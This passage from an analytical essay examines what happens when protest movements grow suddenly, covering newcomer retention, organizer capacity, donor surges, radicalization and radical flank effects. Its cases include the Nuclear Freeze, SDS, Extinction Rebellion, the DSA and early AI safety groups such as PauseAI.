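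| Nuclear Freeze | No figure | 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers in 1,800 chapters | Unclear; the campaign began in 1979 | 25 national and 55 local paid staff | Merged with SANE (1987) |
| Swedish Pirates | 15,000 members (April 2009) | 50,000 members (June 2009) | 7 weeks | No figure | 16,000 members (February 2011) |
| German Pirates | 12,000 members (September 2011) | 34,000 members (end of 2012) | 15 months | National press officer and part-time office manager | 24,438 members (January 2015) |
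| Extinction Rebellion | 10,000 pledges (April 2019) | 60,000 more supporters claimed (May 2019) | 1 month | About 150 people on living expenses (early 2020) | 230 British local groups (2024), down from 420 (2021) |
| PauseAI | 200 volunteer applications a month (mid-2026) | No figure | No figure | About 20 regular volunteers in Britain | Too early |

The Freeze's volunteer, chapter and staff numbers come from Kleidman's *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994). The volunteer figure is rougher than it looks, because Kleidman probably multiplied the number of chapters by an assumed number of activists in each. He assumed 20 to 40 activists per chapter for SANE's earlier campaign against nuclear tests, and his range for the Freeze works out to 25 to 40 for each of its 1,800 chapters.

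The Freeze had between 560 and 900 volunteers for each paid worker, about the same ratio that overwhelmed the SDS office in 1965. But most Freeze volunteers had a local group to look after them. In October 1965, SDS had 89 chapters for 10,000 claimed members, or more than 110 each, while a Freeze chapter had a few dozen volunteers, who could plausibly all know one another. Some of those SDS members were surely inactive, so the real difference was smaller. The slave trade committee had about 13,000 signatures for each of its members and felt little strain, because people who signed a petition did not expect a reply. The number of supporters per organizer matters mainly when supporters are waiting for an organizer to do something.

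### What happens to people who wait

An invented example shows how many newcomers a group can lose by making them wait. The group has 100 members, 20 of them organizers, and a news story brings in 5,000 sign-ups. Each organizer can welcome 10 people a month, which means phoning them, meeting them and finding them something to do. At the end of each month, half of the people still waiting lose interest.

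In the first month the organizers welcome 200 people, and half of the 4,800 still waiting lose interest. In the second month they welcome another 200, and half of the remaining 2,200 lose interest, leaving 1,100. The queue falls to 450 after the third month and 125 after the fourth, and the organizers welcome those last 125 in the fifth. In total they welcome 925 people, fewer than one in five of those who signed up.

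Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | People reached |
|---|---|
| None | 925 |
| 10,000 people sign up | About 1,120 |
| The group has 40 organizers | 1,475 |
| One in ten of those welcomed becomes an organizer the next month | 1,500 |
| A quarter of those waiting lose interest each month | About 1,550 |

Doubling the publicity would bring in fewer than 200 extra people, because most of the additional sign-ups would give up before anyone called them. Doubling the number of organizers would help much more, and halving the rate at which people lose interest would help slightly more still. A group that cannot find 20 more organizers in a month might still hold people's interest with a large online meeting or a simple first task.

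The number of organizers can also grow. Grace Mausser co-chairs the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), a left-wing organization that mostly backs candidates inside the Democratic Party. "As we grow, our capacity grows quite a bit," she said in NOTUS's *Democratic Socialists of America Are Seeing Surge in Membership*. Her chapter had just run ten election races and won nine, which gave new organizers experience for the next round. But an election campaign takes months, and few groups could train newcomers to welcome others within a few weeks, as the example assumes.

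If all 925 people join, the 100 original members make up about a tenth of the group. This result depends most on the assumption that everyone who gets a welcome joins. If only one in ten did, there would be 92 or 93 new members, and the original 100 would still have a slim majority. Whether newcomers could outvote the founders therefore depends on how many become voting members, which may be a tiny fraction of the sign-ups.

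### Sudden money

Money can arrive faster than people, since donating takes a minute. In 2017 the National Immigration Law Center, an American legal advocacy organization, joined other groups in filing the first lawsuit against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the center's email list grew from 20,000 to 80,000 within days. The center soon had more than 16,000 individual donors, up from several hundred.

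Donors who respond to a headline often give only once. Bethany Maki, who helps progressive organizations raise money, says they can be "nothing like your core supporters". She advises groups to decide in advance whether they want to keep these donors or simply accept the money. NILC wanted to keep them. Its messages had mostly explained immigration law, so its staff worked with consultants to learn which emails people opened and which links they clicked. They then rewrote the emails to ask ordinary supporters to take part in campaigns. This changed how supporters saw NILC's purpose, but it was not message drift, because NILC's own staff made the change.

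This account comes from a report whose lead author, Adela de la Torre, was NILC's communications director during the surge. It is good evidence of what the staff did. To judge whether it worked, we would need to know how many of the 16,000 donors gave again a year or two later, since getting people to give again is harder than getting them to open an email.

Imagine Black, a community organization in Portland, Oregon, was one of several much smaller organizations that had surges in 2020 and 2021. It gained support for its campaigns on Covid-19 and, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, on policing. It used the extra donations to hire its first full-time fundraiser and its first communications worker. It also created a monthly giving programme for supporters from outside the black community, separate from its existing membership programme. This let it take in many new donors while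 keeping black Portlanders at the centre of the organization. SDS, by contrast, let anybody who came to a National Council meeting vote.

The AAPI Civic Engagement Fund, which makes grants to Asian American and Pacific Islander groups, was much less prepared. After a gunman killed six Asian American women in Atlanta in 2021, the fund received about $20,000 in a day and $50,000 in a week, from more than 500 people. It had no donor database and no standard thank-you letter. Its director, EunSook Lee, was so busy answering emails, some from people who felt unsafe and wanted help, that she didn't think to check the online donations for a couple of weeks.

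Even well-organized groups struggle to turn contacts into members. The Inland Coalition for Immigrant Justice in southern California had 20,000 people signed up for its text messages, and its staff were working out how to persuade even 1,000 of them to pay dues.

Relying on large donors brings a different risk. The Freeze campaign's national office raised up to $1.3 million a year (in 1984 dollars), and Kleidman says much of it came from foundations and wealthy people who did not usually support peace groups. At first the office spent heavily on local organizing, though its field staff was always small, and it later chose to expand its Washington operation instead. Many of the donors left after Reagan's re-election. The office could not then rely on its local groups for money, because it had never required them to pay dues and some would not or could not contribute.

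### From agreement to action

Most people who support a cause never do anything about it, even when it is prominent in the news. In the 1980s NATO planned to station cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and the Dutch peace movement organized a huge demonstration against them. The psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed a sample of the population and found that 74 per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent went to the demonstration, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements.

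For a supporter to become a demonstrator, the movement had to reach them, they had to think that going would make a difference, and they had to be free that day. It also helped to know other people who were going. Few expected the demonstration to stop the missiles, but some thought it might push their government to do more against the arms race. In *On Movements*, Tindall, Stoddart and colleagues stress that it mattered whether people had ties to participants and whether those participants asked them to come.

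Oegema and Klandermans later studied a petition against the same missiles. Of the people who said they intended to sign, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds several months later. Of those who still intended to sign, 14.8 per cent never did, so about 70 per cent of the original group signed. The people who changed their minds tended to be weakly committed, with little support for the campaign among those around them. Those who still intended to sign but didn't had often had no contact with anyone who signed.

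This loss is much slower than in the invented example, where half of those waiting gave up every month. But a petition asks only for a signature, while people who sign up for a group may expect to hear from it soon.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania is closer to a surge, because it turned thousands of local people against the plant almost overnight. Residents formed an organization to keep the plant from restarting. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 per cent of people who agreed with its goals took part in its activities. When asked why, 26 per cent of the others did not know the organization existed, and 8 per cent said nobody had invited them. About a third of the supporters who did not take part therefore gave a reason that the organizers could have addressed. Not all of them would have come, since saying that nobody invited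 you is sometimes a polite excuse.

### Which peace groups survived

The Dutch and Pennsylvanian studies measured who first got involved. Groups are easier to track over the following years than individuals are. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) describes a survey sent to all peace groups with budgets of at least $30,000 in a national directory, and to a random 5 per cent of the rest. In 1988, 411 groups replied, and four years later researchers tried to find them again.

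Of the 411 groups that replied in 1988, 57 were confirmed to have closed or stopped working on peace by 1992. Another 33 could not be reached by phone, and the post office returned their letters. Counting both, 22 per cent of the groups had gone. Smaller groups disappeared more often: 51 of 139 (37 per cent), compared with 39 of the 272 larger ones (14 per cent). These figures by size come from subtracting the groups still on the list in 1992 from those that replied in 1988.

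Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used these data to study why groups closed. The small groups that closed tended to lack a minimum of money and formal structure. Among national organizations, those with a broad peace agenda were more likely to survive, as were those that avoided associations that damaged their public legitimacy. A narrow demand may still be better for attracting people during a surge, while a broad agenda may give them something to do when the original issue fades. The survey cannot confirm this, because the groups that broadened their goals may have been stronger to begin with.

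Surviving groups also did not always keep their members. The median membership of the larger groups fell from 1,500 to 1,000 between the surveys, though their median spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700. Inflation accounts for part of the rise, and the later figures cover only groups that replied again. A group with a few reliable donors can evidently continue after losing many members. Among the smaller groups, both medians fell, membership from 63 to 45 and spending from $6,250 to $2,800.

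These figures probably understate how many groups the surge of the early 1980s created and then lost. The directory listed 8,800 groups in 1986 and only 7,700 in 1987, which means that many had already disappeared before the first questionnaire went out. But some of the losses the figures do show were probably due to the collapse of the Soviet bloc between the two surveys, which would have reduced interest in peace groups however well they treated their newcomers.

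Kleidman's comparison of the Freeze with an older campaign suggests why some local groups lasted. The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936–37, which wanted to keep the United States neutral, had about 1,700 chapters, nearly as many as the Freeze. But most consisted of one or two people helping with events that the national office had planned, and when that office closed, every chapter closed too. Freeze chapters ran their own campaigns and had roots in their towns. Many stayed strong after the national office declined, and some even gained volunteers. Kleidman was a Freeze activist, and the two campaigns took place in very different times. Still, the contrast is large, and the older campaign was no poorer than the Freeze. It spent almost $2 million a year in 1984 dollars and had a staff of 200.

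### Counting the Democratic Socialists

The DSA has had repeated surges since 2016, when Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign started its growth. It had roughly 5,000 members a decade ago and announced in July 2026 that it had passed 120,000, according to The Daily Signal's *DSA Boasts—on July 4—That It Has More Members Than Any Socialist Organization*. Retention can be difficult to measure from membership totals like these.

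In between, the DSA lost a lot of members. Membership approached 100,000 in 2021, but 13,000 people who had joined in 2020 were about to lapse. *A DSA Where There are Millions*, by the DSA caucus Socialist Majority, describes how members phoned and texted people who had stopped paying and invited them to rejoin local campaigns. The DSA also encouraged members to switch from yearly to monthly dues, according to its *GDC Scope of Work*. This may help because people have to decide to renew an annual membership, whereas monthly payments usually continue until they cancel. These efforts may have kept some members, but membership still fell to 71,015 by December 2023.

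Even that total included people who had left. According to Tempest, the DSA considers members in good standing if they have paid dues in the past 12 months, but keeps them on the roster for two more years after they lapse. Someone who joined in November 2020 and never paid again would have counted towards the total until November 2023, so the published total could take three years to show that a surge had failed to last. Lapsed members inflated the Pirate parties' registers in much the same way.

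The number of members paying dues is more informative. It was 50,713 in October 2024 and 92,912 in December 2025, according to City & State's *DSA’s membership nearly doubled since start of Mamdani campaign* (2026). Donald Trump's re-election and Zohran Mamdani's successful campaign for mayor of New York brought the new members in. In the city itself, membership rose from 5,910 to 13,145. (The organization says its 120,000 members break the record that the Socialist Party set in 1912. The older figure counts people who paid dues, so the comparison is fair only if the newer one leaves out lapsed members.)

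The DSA therefore recovered mainly by recruiting again. It had kept enough chapters and members to take in a second wave, which is an achievement for an organization that had been shrinking for years. But its membership totals can hide turnover, as the Pirates' did, so they don't show what share of the people who joined in 2016 or 2020 are still members.

### Does responsibility keep people?

Many organizers believe that people stay if they have something important to do. Somebody who runs a chapter or a petition drive learns skills, makes friends and knows that others depend on them, so they find it harder to leave than someone who only gets emails. Kleidman thinks running local chapters had this effect in the Freeze. He cites research by Steven Barkan and colleagues, which found that activists in an organization with local chapters felt more committed and took part more than those in organizations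 where members dealt only with a central office.

Interviews with long-term activists are consistent with this. For *Persistent Pacifism* (1998), Wehr and Downton talked to thirty persistent peace activists. They thought of themselves as activists, had made peace work part of their everyday lives, felt close to a group and looked for opportunities to act. They had also found ways to cope with criticism and burnout. The thirty long-term environmental activists in Driscoll's *When Ignoring the News and Going Hiking Can Help* (2020) looked after themselves by spending time in nature and sometimes by shutting out bad news. So responsibility can wear people down, and a group that gives a newcomer too much of it might lose that person sooner.

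Keen people volunteer for responsibility and would probably have stayed without it. Interviewing only those who stayed can't show whether responsibility or friendship kept them there, because some of the people who left may also have had close friends in the group and plenty to do. This selection can be strong. In McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that sent volunteers to Mississippi to register black voters, about 90 per cent of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or civic organization, a higher share than among the applicants who failed to turn up. In later work with Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam found that belonging to such organizations predicted future activism only among people who saw themselves as activists and whose friends and groups reinforced that identity.

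Evidence from a single group over time avoids part of the problem, because many of the same people are present throughout. Holland (2004), in *Movement Professionalization*, followed a community organization in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1982 to 1999. Membership and campaigning declined after its first paid organizer resigned. For almost a year it had no paid staff, and a core of volunteers kept it alive but could not start new campaigns. It recovered after it hired experienced organizers, and this pattern repeated in the 1990s. Changes in members' enthusiasm presumably do not explain the pattern. But Holland sat on the group's board, many former members declined to speak to her, and the money that paid for the organizers could have helped in other ways.

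Responsibility probably keeps some people who would otherwise leave, but none of these studies measured how many. A group in the middle of a surge is unusually well placed to find out. It could offer a small, definite job to a random half of its newcomers and, a year later, count how many people in each half are still active. Drawing lots would also be fair, since the group would not have enough jobs for everyone at first.

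## When demands changed and when tactics radicalized

A growing group can change by taking up more issues, by replacing its central demand or by adopting harder tactics. In the six cases, these changes did not always occur together:

| | Issues | Central demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade committee | One | Unchanged, though the Commons voted for a gradual version | Petitions, then quiet lobbying; supporters ran a boycott |
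| SDS | Many from the start | Moved from participatory democracy to revolution | Moved from lawful marches to occupations; a splinter group planted bombs |
| Nuclear Freeze | One until the 1987 merger | Congress softened it; the campaign then tried to cut off funding | Lawful throughout |
| Swedish Pirates | Few until 2012 | Unchanged | Elections |
| German Pirates | Many from 2010 | Became one cause among many | Elections |
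| Extinction Rebellion (XR) | Climate, with more about justice in later wording | Much the same, without the 2025 target | Disruptive from the start, milder from 2023 |
| AI safety groups | Newer groups added jobs, surveillance and other harms | Varies between groups | Mostly lawful; blockades and hunger strikes began before the surge |

SDS is the only one of these movements whose central demand and tactics both became much more radical, so it is a cautionary example but not a typical one.

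### Why groups changed

Newcomers who outnumber the founders may want something different. This happened in SDS by 1966 and among the German Pirates at Chemnitz, and in both organizations ordinary members could turn up and vote. The abolition committee and the Freeze had far more newcomers, but few of them had any say over the national demand. The number of newcomers doesn't determine the direction of change either. The newcomers to SDS were more radical than its founders, while the Pirates' newcomers mainly wanted a broader programme.

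Journalists favor striking events, which gives groups a reason to adopt harder tactics, as Gitlin argued about SDS. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted mentions in British newspapers from March 2022 to March 2025 and found that Just Stop Oil got considerably more than XR, Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023, XR's lawful gathering, The Big One, drew a crowd at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptive protests got more coverage that month.

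But groups do not always respond to the incentive. XR gave up mass disruption even though disruption had made it famous, and the Freeze stayed lawful when national coverage fell sharply after 1983. The press probably has more influence over which part of a movement the public notices than over what each part decides to do.

Organized factions mattered greatly in only one of the six cases, SDS. Progressive Labor brought a new doctrine into the group, though the bombers came from the faction that opposed Progressive Labor. The train protesters at Canning Town had joined XR before its surge. Among the AI groups, the established organizations behind Irreplaceable have added more issues but so far have not introduced more radical tactics.

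Another explanation for radicalization is that groups compete for supporters as a surge ends. In *Unwanted Children*, Della Porta and Tarrow (1986) studied political violence during Italy's 1966–1973 wave of protest. They argued that as the crowds shrank, the remaining groups competed for fewer committed people, and some turned to violence to stand out. Violence therefore made up a larger share of protest late in the wave.

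The violent share of protests can rise even when the number of violent protests falls. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests in one year, 100 of them violent, and 300 protests two years later, 90 of them violent. The violent share has tripled from 10 to 30 per cent, although there were slightly fewer violent protests. A newspaper reader would still think the movement had become much more violent, because most of the peaceful protests had stopped.

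Just Stop Oil fits the idea of competition for a shrinking crowd fairly well, since it appeared in 2022, when XR's press coverage was already declining. Weatherman fits it badly, because it went underground in February 1970, three months before American student protest peaked. The crowd was not yet shrinking, although SDS itself had collapsed. The Freeze lost its crowds but produced no violent wing.

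Frustration may matter more than competition. The sociologist Dana Fisher told Drilled that movements usually begin by working through institutions. If they fail but continue to grow, and the authorities do not crush them, "they tend to radicalize". SDS radicalized after years of marches failed to stop the war. Other movements responded to failure differently. The abolition committee stopped meeting for seven years, the Freeze turned to cutting off funds, and XR decided to become less disruptive after four years of little progress.

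Willingness to use radical tactics also seems to depend on more than conviction. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* followed 1,427 supporters of climate action for a year. Moral conviction and anger predicted intentions to take part in conventional activism, but they predicted radical intentions weakly or not at all. The best predictor of radical intentions was a belief that supporters of climate action have suffered more than its opponents. Younger people were also more willing to use radical tactics. The study measured stated intentions, and many people who say they would break the law never will.

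Finally, the state's response can push protesters towards violence. Della Porta (2014), in *On Violence and Repression*, compared very different outbreaks of political violence and concluded that repression often escalates violence instead of controlling it. Her comparison is good evidence of how this happens, but it can't show how often, because it starts from movements that had turned violent.

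In the cases here, repression more often reduced the number of people willing to take part. Accusations of disloyalty helped silence the British abolitionists in 1793, and tougher protest laws made it harder for XR to ask ordinary people to risk arrest. Just Stop Oil carried on with a few very committed activists, five of whom received prison sentences of four to five years in July 2024. In March 2025 the group announced an end to its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Repression may therefore leave a movement smaller and, for a time, more radical on average, even if no individual member has become more radical.

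The rules about who can vote are the best-supported explanation for changes in demands. Changes in tactics are harder to explain, because frustration was present in every case that escalated but also in several that did not.

### The Clamshell Alliance

The Clamshell Alliance, whose members went to jail in 1977 for occupying the nuclear site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, is a useful test because it made decisions by consensus. In this practice, which the Alliance borrowed from the Quakers, people discuss a proposal until nobody objects strongly enough to block it.

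Fifteen citizens' groups founded the Alliance in July 1976. On 1 August, 18 people who had trained together walked down the railway tracks onto the site as about 500 supporters cheered, according to Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*. Nine months later, about 2,000 people crossed onto the site and police made 1,414 arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *20 Years Later, Nuke Protesters Do It Again*. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook* describes a gentle occupation in which protesters flew kites and played piccolos, and state troopers smiled and threw back a frisbee that had sailed over the fence.

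The occupiers were less united than they appeared. Science for the People's *Fighting Nukes at Seabrook*, written by two participants, reports that this was the first arrest for most of their group. Some members worried mainly about the dangers of nuclear power, while others saw it as one more product of an elitist, profit-seeking system. Both could agree to occupy the building site, but they were less likely to agree on what to do if construction continued.

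In 1978 the Alliance's coordinating committee called off a planned June occupation without consensus from the wider membership. According to Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration*, this decision ultimately split the Alliance into two factions. A regional network of local groups may need weeks to reach a consensus that eighteen people could reach in an afternoon, so as the Alliance grew, it became more likely that someone would have to make an important decision before everyone had agreed.

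The factions also disagreed about cutting fences. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* reports that when an Alliance congress failed to approve an occupation that would involve cutting the fence, the plan's supporters, many of them from the Boston area, formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In 1979 and 1980 they went to the site with wooden shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks, and the authorities fought them off instead of making mass arrests.

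Consensus prevented the kind of takeover that SDS suffered, because supporters of fence-cutting could not capture the Alliance by packing a meeting. They acted under a new name, whereas the train protesters at Canning Town used XR's. But consensus could not keep the fence-cutting supporters in the organization, since a group that can block a proposal but can't offer the proposal's supporters an alternative gives them a good reason to leave.

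It is less clear that growth caused the split. The first 18 occupiers all lived in New Hampshire, so the later influence of Boston activists suggests that new people mattered. But the reactors were still under construction after two years of peaceful protest, which could have made early members impatient too. The Alliance that remained also used confrontational tactics, campaigning to block delivery of the reactor's pressure vessel and blockading the New York Stock Exchange on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 crash.

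### When growth makes a group more cautious

Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of the American abortion rights movement is well-known evidence that growth can moderate an organization. After the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, supporters became harder to mobilize, but attacks by opponents brought many of them back. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* cites Staggenborg's work on how national organizations such as NARAL, a leading abortion rights group, hired professionals and adopted more formal rules. These changes helped the organizations survive and made it easier for them to lobby and bring lawsuits.

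Opponents of abortion blocked access to clinics, and some murdered doctors and clinic staff. Abortion rights activists responded locally by protecting clinics and escorting patients. A movement can evidently grow in response to violence without becoming violent itself.

According to *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), however, professional organizations reduced innovation in the abortion rights movement's tactics and strategy even as they helped it survive. Weber and Michels would have expected both effects. The paper associates innovation more with individual activists, who were prominent on the anti-abortion side.

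It is hard to tell how much of the caution comes from the staff and rules. An organization that has already decided to work through courts and legislatures will hire lawyers and lobbyists, so its moderation may come before the hiring. Similarly, the Freeze's leaders chose lawful methods at the outset, and Harold Willens brought in media consultants later.

Paying people does not reliably make a group cautious either. XR was covering many activists' living expenses while mass arrest was still its main tactic. Central control isn't enough to make a group cautious, since Just Stop Oil was both more centralized and more disruptive than XR. Zald and Ash's view that a group's direction depends on what its leaders want fits these cases better than Michels's view does.

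### What radical tactics do to the rest of a movement

Groups that stay moderate still have to deal with the tactics of others in their movement. Psychologists and sociologists have tested what happens to public opinion when part of a movement becomes more disruptive, mostly by showing people descriptions of protests and varying the details.

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) reported six experiments with 3,399 participants, by Psyciencia's count. The protests concerned causes on both left and right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalizing property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions. In five, they also supported its central cause less. These effects were largely independent of people's earlier views on the issue. Participants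 thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

These experiments don't show what happens to a moderate group when a different group is disruptive. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether the public would lump the groups together and turn against both, or whether the moderate group would look more reasonable by comparison. Researchers call the second outcome a positive radical flank effect.

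Participants read about one group whose tactics and aims varied, and then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. The first experiment, with 1,116 Americans, was about animal rights. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group had blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and in some cases advocated violence, and 5.01 when it had held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the other group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars.

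Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost almost a full point on the seven-point scale, about four times what the moderate group gained. A movement made up mostly of radicals would therefore lose more than it gained.

Tactics mattered much more than aims. A group that threw stones made the moderate climate group more popular, but a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year did not. These results therefore offer little support to campaigners who hope to look moderate beside another group's sweeping demand.

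Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. In real life, people may hear about the groups weeks apart and remember only that "climate protesters" threw stones.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the same effect during a real campaign (Ostarek et al., 2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to feel more favourable towards Friends of the Earth.

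The protest can account for only part of that rise. Support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil. Average awareness rose by about 0.2 points, which implies an increase in support of about 0.02. The actual increase was 0.06, so Just Stop Oil would explain about a third of it even if the link was entirely causal. A United Nations climate conference was also in the news that fortnight and may explain much of the rest. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, but this could easily have been chance.

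Later attempts to find a radical flank effect have had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, far more than in earlier experiments. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less they supported the group and climate policies, and the less willing they were to join the movement. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group.

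*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. Simpson and colleagues had expected something similar. They also warned that a movement's opponents might persuade the public that the moderates and radicals were one group.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examines how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected opinions of Fridays for Future, which held authorized marches. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Every ten recent articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 per cent on left-leaning news sites and lowered them by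 5 per cent on right-leaning sites.

These effects appeared within a 30-day window, and the benefit to the moderates did not last. Over longer periods, support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters rose less after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news articles are unusually opinionated, so the percentages don't apply to the general public, but the split between left and right is still a reason to distrust averages. Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Republicans and Democrats, but their participants read neutral descriptions rather than hostile newspaper coverage.

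Violence by radicals seems to hurt moderates more than disruption does. Chamberlain and Madsen found in a 2025 review that radical flanks can help or hurt moderates, but they thought harm was more likely when radicals use violence, according to a summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. This evidence makes PauseAI's fear of being associated with violence around AI reasonable, though most of the research is about climate change and none of these studies tested the effect of a threat against a named person.

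### Why attention and support can move apart

A protest can make people think more about an issue and lower their opinion of the protesters without changing their view of the policy, because these responses have different causes. People only need to hear about the protest and remember its subject to think more about the issue. Their opinion of the protesters depends largely on whether they think the protesters behaved decently. Support for the policy also depends on its costs and on what people already believed, and one news story may not change either.

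Clara Vandeweerdt's experiments show that a protest can draw attention to an issue without winning agreement. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), some participants read a news article about a disruptive protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain, and others did not. Readers were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about the Danish blockade, a protest against new motorways, became more supportive of building motorways, while their general concern about climate change stayed the same.

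Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial that used a wider range of real coverage: 100 articles drawn at random from two years of mainstream news about disruptive environmental protests. The researchers compared 2,573 people who had each just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. The readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. Because the trial measured attitudes immediately after reading, it shows that an article can have this effect, but not whether the effect lasts until the next election.

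Extreme protests can raise concern about an issue while lowering sympathy for the protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and the other with 511 people in Britain. In both, participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of those who held a peaceful rally. In the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, the extreme protest also made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. This contradicts the French result, which came from a sample more than fifteen times larger, but the two studies made different comparisons. The French researchers compared protests with no protest and asked about policies such as a carbon tax, which people can dislike even if they worry more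 about the climate. Nylund's team compared extreme protests with moderate ones and asked about concern.

A movement can also become well known without the public learning what it wants. In July 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people in Britain about Just Stop Oil. While 83 per cent had heard of the group, only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was small and not representative, but the gap between these figures is too large to dismiss. About 14 per cent of newspaper articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of the group's demand.

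Journalists also gave activists less chance to explain themselves as the campaign went on. The researchers read 60 randomly selected articles from April 2022 and June 2023. Most of the April 2022 articles quoted an activist, but by June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved, and more articles quoted politicians and annoyed members of the public.

Coverage of oil and gas licences rose and fell roughly in step with coverage of Just Stop Oil, so the protests may have helped put licences on the political agenda. But in the months when Just Stop Oil was most famous, this pattern did not hold, and newspapers wrote about the protesters instead of the licences.

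## Why some causes become partisan and others do not

Climate change is one of the issues that divide Americans most sharply by party. Yet around 1970, environmental protection had support in both parties, and Richard Nixon, a Republican president, created the Environmental Protection Agency. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), founded in 1980, also won support from both parties and kept it. Whether AI will become a partisan issue is still unsettled.

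### How environmentalism split

The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes. In 1980, according to Dykstra's *Once upon a time …*, it rated Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, 15 points higher than Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat. Fifteen years later, Gore was a vice president known for his environmentalism, and Gingrich, as Speaker of the House, was leading a revolt against green policies. Two politicians are weak evidence of a wider shift, but the polls moved in the same direction.

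AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* traces the split using the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending grew faster among Republicans in the 1980s, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. Republican support then fell steeply while Democratic support stayed about the same. Gallup, which has asked similar questions since 1997, found a gap of 15 points that year and more than 50 in 2021.

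Republicans' dislike of big government does not seem to have made their turn against environmental rules inevitable, because they also disliked it in the 1980s, when Republican voters became more pro-environment. The law scholar Daniel Farber writes that Ronald Reagan was sharply hostile to regulation early in his presidency, then moderated and personally championed the international agreement to protect the ozone layer. Republican voters evidently did not just copy his early views.

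General polarization doesn't explain well why some causes become partisan either. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant gap between left and right over climate change, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have about as much party conflict as the United States, but AI Impacts finds almost no partisan division over the environment in those two countries.

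In a report for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger attributes the partisan split over environmentalism to choices that particular people made. In the late 1980s, environmentalists turned towards climate change, and they and climate scientists formed alliances with Democrats. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* quotes one of these Democrats, Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado, who wanted to "ride the global warming issue" because saving energy would be good policy even if the theory was wrong. In 1992, the Sierra Club and other environmental groups endorsed Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Heninger writes in *Environmentalism's Partisanship* that campaigners did not pursue similar alliances with Republicans, who were still receptive.

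Two legislative failures followed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, which would have taxed energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. Gingrich opposed it and won control of the House the next year. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose approach the entire Senate had already rejected. In Heninger's account, these failures gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans.

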